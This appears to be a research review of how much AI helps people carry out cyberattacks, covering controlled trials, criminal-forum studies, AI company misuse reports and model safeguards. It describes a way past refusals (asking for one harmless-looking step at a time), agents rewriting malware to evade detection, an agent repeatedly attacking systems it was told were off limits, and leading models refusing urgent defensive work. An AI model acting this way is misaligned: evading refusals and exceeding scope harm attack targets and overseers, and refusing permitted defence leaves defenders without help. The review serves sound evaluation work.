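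RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, even with no security expertise. The instructions make this plausible, but RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so the re-test did not measure how often beginners would succeed. A beginner might choose the wrong target, give up during installation or fail to notice that a process had stopped. RAND expects installation to become easier, partly because chatbots can help with it.

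In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. RAND warns that attackers' agents could similarly exploit systems that someone else has already broken into and nobody has fully repaired. Because at least one run did not start from a clean system, the times and costs may be slightly too low. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the cost of eight hours of a person's work.

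The challenges had no active defenders, and RAND notes that attack tests leave out the help that AI gives defenders. The re-test therefore does not show that beginners can now break into well-defended companies. RAND's narrower claim, that unskilled people may soon be able to exploit many systems whose owners have not installed updates, is much better supported. RAND also thinks that tests without active defenders may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models.

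RAND did not test people using the newer models as chatbots, so its results cannot separate the improvement due to newer models from the improvement due to the agent's tools. AISI's scaffold experiment, which kept the same model, shows that better tools alone can raise performance.

A grade therefore applies to a model together with its tools, budget and safeguards. A model that AI companies would reasonably grade low as a chatbot could be above that level once a user connects it to a coding agent. A developer can limit which tools its own service provides, but has much less control over a model that people can download. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weights model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new ranges. Users of the open-weights model can choose their own scaffold and remove its safeguards, so a grade that assumes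 the developer's set-up may not describe the system an attacker uses.

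## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

Automated tests measure what a model can do by itself. At the low level, a person still has to plan and carry out the attack, so how much AI helps that person (the "uplift") matters more. Four trials of attack skills from 2024 to 2026 had seemingly conflicting results. Two found no reliable benefit, one found a modest benefit, and the latest found a very large one.

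### How a trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and the rest to a control group with baseline resources such as a search engine. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the model might also be keener or more skilled, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or those traits caused a difference in results. Random assignment balances such traits on average. Small groups can still end up unbalanced, so some researchers first sort participants by skill and then randomise within each level.

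The main outcomes are usually the share of people who complete the task and the time they take. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call the difference between people with and without AI "harmful capability uplift" when the task is harmful. They argue that safety research should focus on measuring this uplift because benchmarks leave out the user.

The method comes from medicine, but it is harder to apply to AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials or were running one. One worry was that people in the control group would secretly use AI. Patients in a drug trial can rarely get a drug that the researchers withhold, but anyone in a control group can open a chatbot on a phone. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 30% to 48%, and one in five people in the control group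 secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 33.6%, so the measured uplift falls from 18 percentage points to 14.4. Some researchers lend participants locked-down laptops, or let them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

Participants also know whether they have AI, whereas patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Someone who expects AI to help may try harder, and someone in the control group may give up early. Researchers can still hide which group each participant was in from the people who mark the results.

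A provider can update a model during a trial without notice. One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model had started to refuse more requests. Even if the model stays the same, a trial's result can go out of date as people become more experienced with AI. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but more for the same person after six months of practice.

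Criminals do not volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students and professionals, whose motives are different. A trial can also cover only a few of the many ways to attack a system, so AI that does not help with those might still help with others.

### Meta's trial of 2024

Wan and colleagues asked 62 volunteers from Meta's staff to attempt hacking exercises. Half were experts in attacking systems. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical jobs outside security. Each person spent an hour on one exercise with search engines but no model, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. Each exercise had several phases, from exploring the network to gaining greater control of the machine.

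With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished an exercise in either hour. One expert said the model was good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. By this account, the model had plenty of general knowledge but little ability to help with execution.

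Everyone used the model in the second hour, so this was not a randomised trial. Comparing people with themselves cancels out differences in skill between them. But participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Some may also have felt rushed in the second hour because it ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make the model look less useful. Wan and colleagues acknowledged all of these problems. They could have avoided the learning problem by having half the participants start with the model.

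The researchers concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. That was a fair summary for a 2024 chatbot, but it is weak evidence about later models.

### RAND's trial of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial, which RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading or near-leading models that year.

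To learn about attackers below expert level, RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions.

| Result with AI compared with no AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

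Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND's uplift estimates for complete chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. RAND found limited evidence that novices gain more than technical people.

At the measured speed ratio, a challenge that took a novice five and a half hours without AI would take two and a half hours with it. The ratio leaves out everyone who did not finish, including the slowest people in the control group, so AI may have saved more time than the ratio suggests. But so few people finished that chance could have affected the ratio more than this omission did.

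### Onboarding and execution

RAND also looked at where in each attack chain the AI helped, and found that novices gained most on the first questions. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. The alternative is "execution" uplift, in which AI improves performance on every part of the attack.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred novices attempt five questions and must solve each one to see the next.

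| Group | Solve the first question | Solve each later question they reach | Finish the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 80% | 20 people |
| AI with onboarding uplift only | 80% | 80% | 33 people |
| AI with execution uplift | 55% | 88% | 33 people |

Both kinds of help add 13 finishers, so the completion rate alone cannot show which one occurred. With onboarding uplift, the model helps more people start, but after that they do no better than anyone else.

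Onboarding uplift matters for the low level because much of the help that gets a beginner started is public information, such as what the terms mean, what the common tools are for and what people usually try first. Microsoft's low level allows a model to explain these things. RAND's result therefore suggests that novices may have gained most from the kind of help that a company would consider least dangerous. The result does not establish this, because participants could ask the chatbots for anything, including commands and code, and RAND did not test a model that could only explain public information.

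*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a small case study that gives an idea of what onboarding might involve. One of its two authors, an undergraduate with no hacking experience, spent almost a year attempting security exercises with an AI agent. She found that the agent's overview, structure and guidance made it easier to begin. However, she had worked with computer systems for about six years, so a complete beginner might have had a different experience. One person's account is not a measure of uplift, but it fits RAND's description.

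RAND recommended that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. This will be difficult if the main obstacle for new attackers is getting started, because trainee defenders need the same introductory explanations.

The motivation part of onboarding is hard to interpret because participants knew they had AI. They may have kept going because its advice was good or because they expected it to be. The reason matters to someone judging the model but much less to a company under attack. RAND advised security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

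The pattern may also understate how much AI helps with later steps. In the table above, 80 people with onboarding uplift reach the second question, compared with 50 without AI. The extra 30 are probably weaker than the rest. If they still solve later questions as often as the others, AI may be helping them there too, even though success rates are the same with and without AI. Fewer people also reach the later questions, which makes any difference harder to detect.

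### How a real effect can be missed

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the model has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. The standard error shows how much a measured difference typically varies by chance. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If RAND's 157 participants had been divided evenly by skill and by access to AI, each group would have had about 40 people. With groups of that size and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an uplift of 18 points would have an interval from −4 to +40. Even if AI made no difference, about 11% of such trials would show a gap of 18 points or more in either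 direction.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would find a significant result only about 36% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 120 people per group, or nearly 1,600 if the uplift were 5 points. If people in the group without AI secretly used it, and this cut the measured uplift from 18 points to 14.4, the trial would need about 190 people per group instead of 120.

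Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with their interviewees. The median trial had only 110 participants, or 55 per group if split into two equal groups. With groups of that size and success rates near 50%, a difference has to reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Small trials can also overstate the uplift from AI. With 40 people per group, only a gap of about 22 points or more is statistically significant. If the true uplift is 18 points, every significant result will exaggerate it. Journals and newspapers prefer significant results, so readers may mostly see the exaggerated ones.

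The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors from four groups. Novices gained 13 points more from AI than technical participants did, but with 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −18 to +44. RAND's data are therefore compatible with novices gaining much more from AI than technical participants, or somewhat less.

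When almost everyone fails a harder chain, a trial cannot distinguish people who nearly succeeded from people who never got started. It can still rule out a large benefit, because if none of 40 people with AI completes the chain, the true success rate with AI is unlikely to be above about 7%.

### Counting steps instead of whole attacks

A trial can get more information from the same number of people by recording how far each of them gets through a task. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. They designed eight tasks that a "script kiddie" (slang for an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's code) might attempt, and divided each into smaller steps. Experts checked that the steps were feasible.

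The researchers first tested ten models. The models rarely refused when asked for one harmless-looking step at a time, even though they recognised the danger when asked about it separately. Most of them wrote code that worked. In the trial with people, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with AI-written code or with the internet alone. Those with the code completed an average of 0.88 more steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71.

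That result is statistically significant, but the result of a second analysis is not. The second analysis compared the two groups within each task and then combined the eight results. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI-written code would do better than one without, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%. Che and colleagues suggest that eight tasks were too few for this analysis, which is plausible. People with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time if the code made no difference.

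Together, the two analyses suggest a modest benefit. That benefit comes from working attack code, which is above Microsoft's low level because it goes beyond public information and helps someone carry out an attack.

Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who did tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had the code. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway. If the researchers identified the weaker participants by their results without AI, some of them had probably just had a bad day and would have done better the second time.

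A biology trial found a similar pattern. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on a series of laboratory tasks. AI made no significant difference to the share who completed the whole procedure, which was 6.6% in the internet group. But novices with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks and were probably more likely to get through the intermediate steps.

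Wrong advice may partly explain why the benefit was so small. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported from the participants' transcripts that the models had often been wrong. Newer models gave more accurate advice. If the same is true of security, RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots probably understates how much a chatbot can help a novice now, even if the chatbot doesn't act as an agent.

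### Experienced testers with an agent

The largest effect comes from a trial in which people used an agent. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, or attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair an agent, Claude Code running the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model.

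Each participant had eight hours to attack a private copy of the same simulated company network. They knew only its entry address and which systems they had permission to test. Some systems faced the internet, but participants could reach the internal ones only by breaking in further. Participants could report as many security problems as they found. Experts checked the evidence for each problem and scored its severity from 1 to 8 points.

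| Result | With the agent | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of problems found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Broke into internal systems | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher. If the agent made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a result this lopsided would happen about four times in 10,000. The difference of 50 percentage points in reaching internal systems is also too large to be luck, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if we treat the two groups as independent. A trial with 20 people per group can detect an effect of this size, but it would almost certainly miss an uplift of 5 points.

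The agent helped some people more than others. Someone without AI got the highest score, and people without AI found 16 problems that nobody with the agent found. Twelve of the 13 assisted people who reached the internal systems got in through the same web application. Two unassisted people found a different way in, which did not work for anyone with the agent. An agent may therefore lead many people to use the same route, which could help defenders if they can block it.

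It is less clear how much the people contributed. The agent alone scored 76, more than the average person who used it, but it did not get into the internal systems. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents can get further together than either can alone, and some of their examples support this. One participant kept going after the agent reported that it had run out of options, and the agent later broke through. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. But the agent worked alone only once, and even an agent that succeeds half the time could easily fail a single run. More runs are needed to show whether it needs a person.

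People with the agent also made more mistakes in their reports. Experts rejected 25.5% of the problems they reported, compared with about 19% of those reported by people without AI. One participant named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords. The participants had experience, and beginners would probably have caught fewer errors.

The agent often attacked off-limits systems, even though participants had told it which ones it could test. People with the agent made 505 such attempts, compared with 8 by those without it, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. This is mostly a problem for legitimate testers, since criminals don't have permission to attack any of the systems.

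### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | AI tool | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 novices and experts | Chatbot of 2024 | No significant difference |
| RAND | 157 novices and technical people | Chatbots of 2025 | 18 and 5 points of uplift on the easiest chain, mostly not significant overall |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | AI-written code | 0.88 more steps, significant in one of two analyses |
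| Yu and colleagues | 40 people with penetration-testing experience | Agent of 2026 | More than twice the mean score, clearly significant |

The tool is probably the main reason for the difference, as RAND's re-test with agents also suggests. But the trial by Yu and colleagues has the same weakness as the re-test, because its agent used a newer model than the chatbots in the earlier trials. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of a better model, researchers would have to give the same model to one group as a chatbot and to another as an agent.

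The trials also measured success differently. Participants had to solve every part of a RAND attack chain to complete it, so someone who got stuck near the end counted as a failure. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, participants could look for easier problems elsewhere and earn points for each one. An open-ended task like this gives AI more chances to help and makes that help easier to measure. It is also closer to the situation of a criminal who will break into any system they can, while RAND's design is closer to that of an attacker who needs to get into a particular one.

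Refusals may have reduced the measured uplift in RAND's trial, where half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because its safety measures would not often interrupt authorised testing. Che and colleagues avoided most refusals by asking for one small step at a time.

The evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Novices gained more than technical people in RAND's trial, and weaker novices gained more than stronger ones in the trial by Che and colleagues, though neither result is firm. In contrast, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained the most in a hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the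 contest cannot show that AI caused the difference. Both patterns could still be real. A chatbot can teach novices the basics that experts already know, whereas an agent produces a lot of work that somebody has to direct and check, which is easier for an expert.

None of the four trials gave the control group an older model, so they all measured the benefit of having AI instead of no AI. Microsoft's baseline includes existing models. The agent in the latest trial might provide almost no uplift over that baseline, because other companies sell similar agents. The people without AI may also have been at an unusual disadvantage. Nearly all the respondents in a survey published with the trial already used language models in their testing work, and someone who suddenly has to work without a familiar tool may do worse than someone who never had it.

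None of the trials tested low-level help on its own. Researchers could do so with three groups: one with a search engine, one with a model that explains public information but refuses to plan or write attack code, and one with the same model without those limits. The difference between the first two groups would be the uplift from low-level help. The trial would need about 360 people, 120 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference between those two groups. RAND recruited fewer than half as many people. If the effect of low-level help is smaller than 18 points, as most companies seem to assume, the trial would have to be larger.

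## What is observed of real use

Trials show what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to attack something, but not what offenders choose to do with it. The evidence on real use seems contradictory. Posts on criminal forums suggest that AI had changed hacking very little by mid-2026, while AI developers describe break-ins in which agents did most of the work.

### Talk on criminal forums

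In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it), and kept the whole of any thread with a matching post. This gave them 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Many probably had little to do with AI, because the search words also included "model" and "prompt".

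The researchers then selected 3,203 threads to read closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a sorting program had identified. They used a language model running on their own computers to find the other 2,603, which seemed to be about AI coding or hacking. Two researchers read the sample, and one of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About 80% of the threads the model chose were relevant, but it was almost always wrong about the details, such as whether AI had helped someone past an obstacle. Its choices also made AI coding look much more common than it was. In the random threads, forum members more often used AI in other ways.

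Up to the end of 2025, AI mostly replaced things programmers already did, such as pasting in other people's code, looking up error messages and consulting cheat sheets. One forum member had tried ten scripts for listing the subject lines of his emails, and none did what he wanted until ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Most success stories were about ordinary programming like this, often for a day job or a hobby. The people who benefited could usually program already, so they knew what to ask for and could correct its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

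Low-skilled members got little out of AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made attack scripts, which sellers often give away once the scripts become less effective. A beginner with a working script gains little from a chatbot that writes a worse one. AI has less room to provide uplift for this kind of crime because the existing resources are already good.

Beginners also come to the forums for company and a sense of belonging, so Hughes and colleagues think people exaggerate the role of unrestricted chatbots as hacking teachers. Sellers advertised several such chatbots for criminals, and many members asked for free access, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent makers of one product admitted that anybody could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals). In one of the study's clearest cases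 of low-level help, some members posted long AI-written explanations of basic security concepts to improve their reputations, but the posts mainly annoyed other members.

These findings seem at odds with RAND's trial, in which AI seemed to help novices most at the start of an attack. One possible reason is that RAND's participants had no community to teach them. Another is that people who learn from a chatbot have less need to ask questions on a forum, so a study of forums would miss them.

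### Bots, emails and social fraud

AI made more difference in schemes that depend on volume and earn very little per attempt. Forum members used it to run social media bots and to fill websites meant to attract search traffic and advertising money. Platforms often catch bots by their repetitive behaviour, and generated text makes that repetition harder to spot. Operators still did a lot of work by hand, such as editing the text and introducing automated posts slowly to avoid a ban.

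Romance scammers used AI to talk to more victims at once or to make conversations with a few victims more convincing. One scammer described answering messages in a cloned voice to win people's trust. Others complained that potential victims had become more suspicious or had turned to chatbots for romance instead.

Hughes and colleagues also list approach emails, the first messages a fraudster sends to a victim, among the tasks where AI has had more effect. Their evidence for this is weaker. They acknowledge that the forums offered little direct insight into fraud against companies and consumers, and suggest that more professional groups carry it out elsewhere. The phishing trials are better evidence that AI can write such emails, but they cannot show how many criminals use it to do so.

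### The forums after January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. The extended collection has 175,290 threads, which implies a rise from about 2,600 matching threads a month to about 11,000. Part of that rise could come from changes in the database or the search.

From January, many forum members began using Claude for coding, as ordinary programmers were doing. They still used it mostly for general programming, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Members who discussed agents mainly used them for dull administrative work and for bots. Several members announced finishing a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it.

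The researchers argue that if AI had transformed hacking, forum members would be selling tools and guides for it, as they did with earlier methods. This argument is reasonable but weaker for agents. When members asked for certain kinds of automated bot, others told them to use an agent from an ordinary company instead. Anyone can buy these agents from their makers, so criminals could be using them without a criminal market for them.

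The study also covers only forums that anyone can join. Invitation-only groups and state hackers do not discuss their work there, and an offender who finds a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret.

### Early reports from AI companies

AI companies can see what people type into their models, including people who never post on a forum. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models to look up public information, translate text, correct code and do basic programming. Apart from the programming, most of this use fits Microsoft's low level. OpenAI concluded that its models gave attackers only limited help beyond what other public tools offered.

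Google's catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks covers a wider range. Rodriguez and colleagues used it to design their tests and published examples from each stage of an attack. The table groups some of these examples by the kind of help involved.

| Stage | Research, writing or sorting | Building or carrying out an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching published vulnerabilities, or a target's staff and systems | Taking apart security software to see how it works |
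| Preparation | Inventing company profiles | Adding encryption to malware |
| Delivery and break-in | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive | Exploiting routers |
| After the break-in | Finding sensitive documents in a large collection | Automating theft from hacked email accounts |

The table shows that attackers look for information at every stage of an attack, including after they have broken in. One listed use, finding sensitive documents in a large collection, fits the low level as OpenAI defined it in 2023, but not as Microsoft defines it.

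Rodriguez and colleagues did not publish a count for each example, so their paper doesn't show how much of the misuse was research. The catalogue also records attempts, some of which may have failed. Google collected it before the paper came out in 2025, so it mostly describes attackers using chatbots rather than today's agents.

### Drafting and translation for scams

OpenAI's reports describe many cases of offenders using AI to write and translate. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders were adding AI to their existing work rather than building new methods around it. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. CyberScoop also saw the report as evidence that attackers were automating established methods.

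OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. The phishing trials did not measure this benefit. OpenAI later banned accounts connected to romance, investment and fake-police scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's October 2026 report covered propaganda rather than cyberattacks, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

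A ban shows that scammers found a model worth using, but not that it brought them more victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. A single company therefore sees only part of what a scammer does and may not know whether the scam worked.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

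*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other attack tools | 69% |
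| Making malicious files harder to detect or analyse | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation, especially writing malicious code and hiding it. Far fewer used Claude to move through a network they had already entered. Even the preparation is well above the lowest level.

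Over the year, users shifted somewhat from preparing attacks to working inside victims' systems. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score measures how worrying an account looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

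Four in five of the accounts used the agent Claude Code. Users who had only the chatbot had about the same risk scores as users who had only the agent. An agent may still add risk, because the analysis covered only accounts that had done something serious enough for a ban, which left out chatbot users who asked only harmless questions.

A count of techniques can miss differences in how people use a model. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The group received the maximum score because it had connected Claude Code to attack tools and let it carry out most of an attack by itself. Similarly, if one person asked a model about certain techniques to understand them and another asked about the same ones to have an agent use them, the list of techniques would be the same for both.

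### Agents in real attacks

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was finding more cases of this kind. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. People still chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to collect public information and list people to target, much like the water company summary. It also used AI to run commands on victims' systems, and its AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. A reviewer who saw only the public-source research might have considered it low-level help.

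In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic takes these cases as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases show that some individuals and small groups can now run large campaigns, but they do not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic stresses that it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical misuse. Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's account of the attack but not necessarily of how much the AI did.

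Google's reports show a similar shift, though a more gradual one than their headlines suggest. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive, and that some malware now used it to change its own behaviour while running. The uses Google described three months later were still mostly familiar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* lists coding, gathering information about targets, researching publicly known vulnerabilities and help after a break-in. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Google also reported the first attacker it had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented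 this by finding it first.

In November, Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes one of the systems behind that claim. The system examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and tried to attack computers that had not yet installed them. Much of the information it needed was therefore public, but it could act on that information without a person directing each step.

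Google found stolen data on the system's server but did not say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. His description is more cautious than the headline and fits the evidence better. Google also has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI security product.

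### How security testers use AI

Professional penetration testers use many of the same skills as attackers and can talk about their work more openly. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, about 62% of whom worked in security. In the previous 12 months, 159 of the 167 had used AI tools for testing.

Only 14 of those 159 people (8.8%) relied mainly on a conversational tool such as ChatGPT. More than half mainly used general coding agents, and most of the others used agents designed for penetration testing or agents they had customised themselves.

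The researchers also asked how people divided the work with AI. Sixty people mainly gave the AI a goal and supervised while it planned and carried out the steps. Just 18 mainly used it for what the survey calls local assistance, where the person decides each step and the AI helps with small parts. Local assistance is not always low-level help, because it can include writing attack code as well as finding and explaining information.

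About 87% of users said the tools still needed a person to intervene at least sometimes, and 75% substantially checked the AI's answers before acting on them.

The survey is good evidence that a chatbot is no longer the usual tool for the testers who answered it, but much weaker evidence about testers elsewhere, and weaker still about criminals. The respondents were volunteers from security communities and their contacts, and people who like AI tools may have been more willing to take part. About 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the choice of models differs from that in many other countries.

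### Misuse that nobody counts

Reports about banned accounts probably make low-level misuse look rarer than it is. Suppose 1,000 offenders use a model, 900 of them only to ask about public information and 100 to write malware. If the developer detects 1% of those who ask questions and 50% of those who write malware, it bans 9 question-askers and 50 malware writers. Malware writers then make up 85% of the banned accounts but only 10% of the offenders.

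The true detection rates are unknown, but a difference of this kind is likely. Someone planning an attack who asks what a security notice means looks the same as an administrator or a student asking the same question, so a developer has no reason to ban them. If that person later attacks an unpatched computer with a ready-made script, the victim will probably never learn that a chatbot explained the flaw. Developers also cannot monitor people who run open-weights models on their own computers.

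The forum study and the developers' reports can both be right, because they describe different offenders. Most people on open forums may gain little from AI while a few capable groups use it to attack hundreds of organisations. The forum study is better evidence of whether AI is creating new attackers, and the developers' reports of how much damage existing ones can do.

The sources also cover different periods. Most of the forum threads and all of Google's catalogue date from before 2026, the year many forum members and ordinary programmers started using Claude for coding. Anthropic's 832 accounts cover the transition, while its later cases and the survey of testers come from a period when capable agents were widely available. Hughes and colleagues closely read 3,203 threads from the earlier period but only 575 from the extended one, so their finding that AI has changed hacking very little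 is much better supported for chatbots than for agents.

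## Which security questions models answer

A developer can make a very capable model give only low-level help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while users have to apply for Mythos. According to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, Anthropic tested an earlier pair on CyberGym, which is based on real vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% while Fable 5 scored zero. Fable 5 had the same skills, but filters checked each request. When a filter blocked a request, an older model answered instead and the user got a notice.

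A much weaker model may refuse questions it could safely answer. In a 2024 test, Code Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, refused most of the harmless security requests.

### Four ways to respond

When a user asks how a newly published vulnerability works, a model can give all the detail the user wants. It can instead give a general answer that explains the type of flaw and how to fix it but leaves out the steps for exploiting it. OpenAI calls this approach "safe completion". The model can also refuse, or the company behind it can reserve the full answer for users whose identity and work it has checked.

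| Response | Cost to defenders | Cost to students | Cost to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | None, but attackers get the same help | None | None |
| General answer | May lack the detail needed to test a system | Small for theory, larger for practical exercises | Must find the details elsewhere |
| Refusal | Lost time, or a switch to another model | No explanation, even of a textbook topic | Lost time, if the answer is public |
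| Access for verified users | Paperwork, waiting and less privacy | May not qualify | Must pass the checks and accept monitoring |

Giving only a general answer does the least harm when the user just wanted an explanation, as is usual at the low level. Refusing can do serious harm in an emergency. According to *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), leading models refused to help with critical defensive work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face switched to open-weights models as a result.

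Companies can also choose something between answering a request and refusing it. OpenAI may pass a suspicious request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving users only a finished result, such as a patch or a security alert, which gives a malicious user much less opportunity to steer the model.

### The companies' published rules

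In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's filters should block. Two of its four categories are "dual use", meaning useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Security education, textbook practices, historical vulnerabilities, installing updates | Allowed it, apart from mistakes |
| Low-risk dual use | Collecting public information on systems or people, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allowed many requests but blocked a large share |
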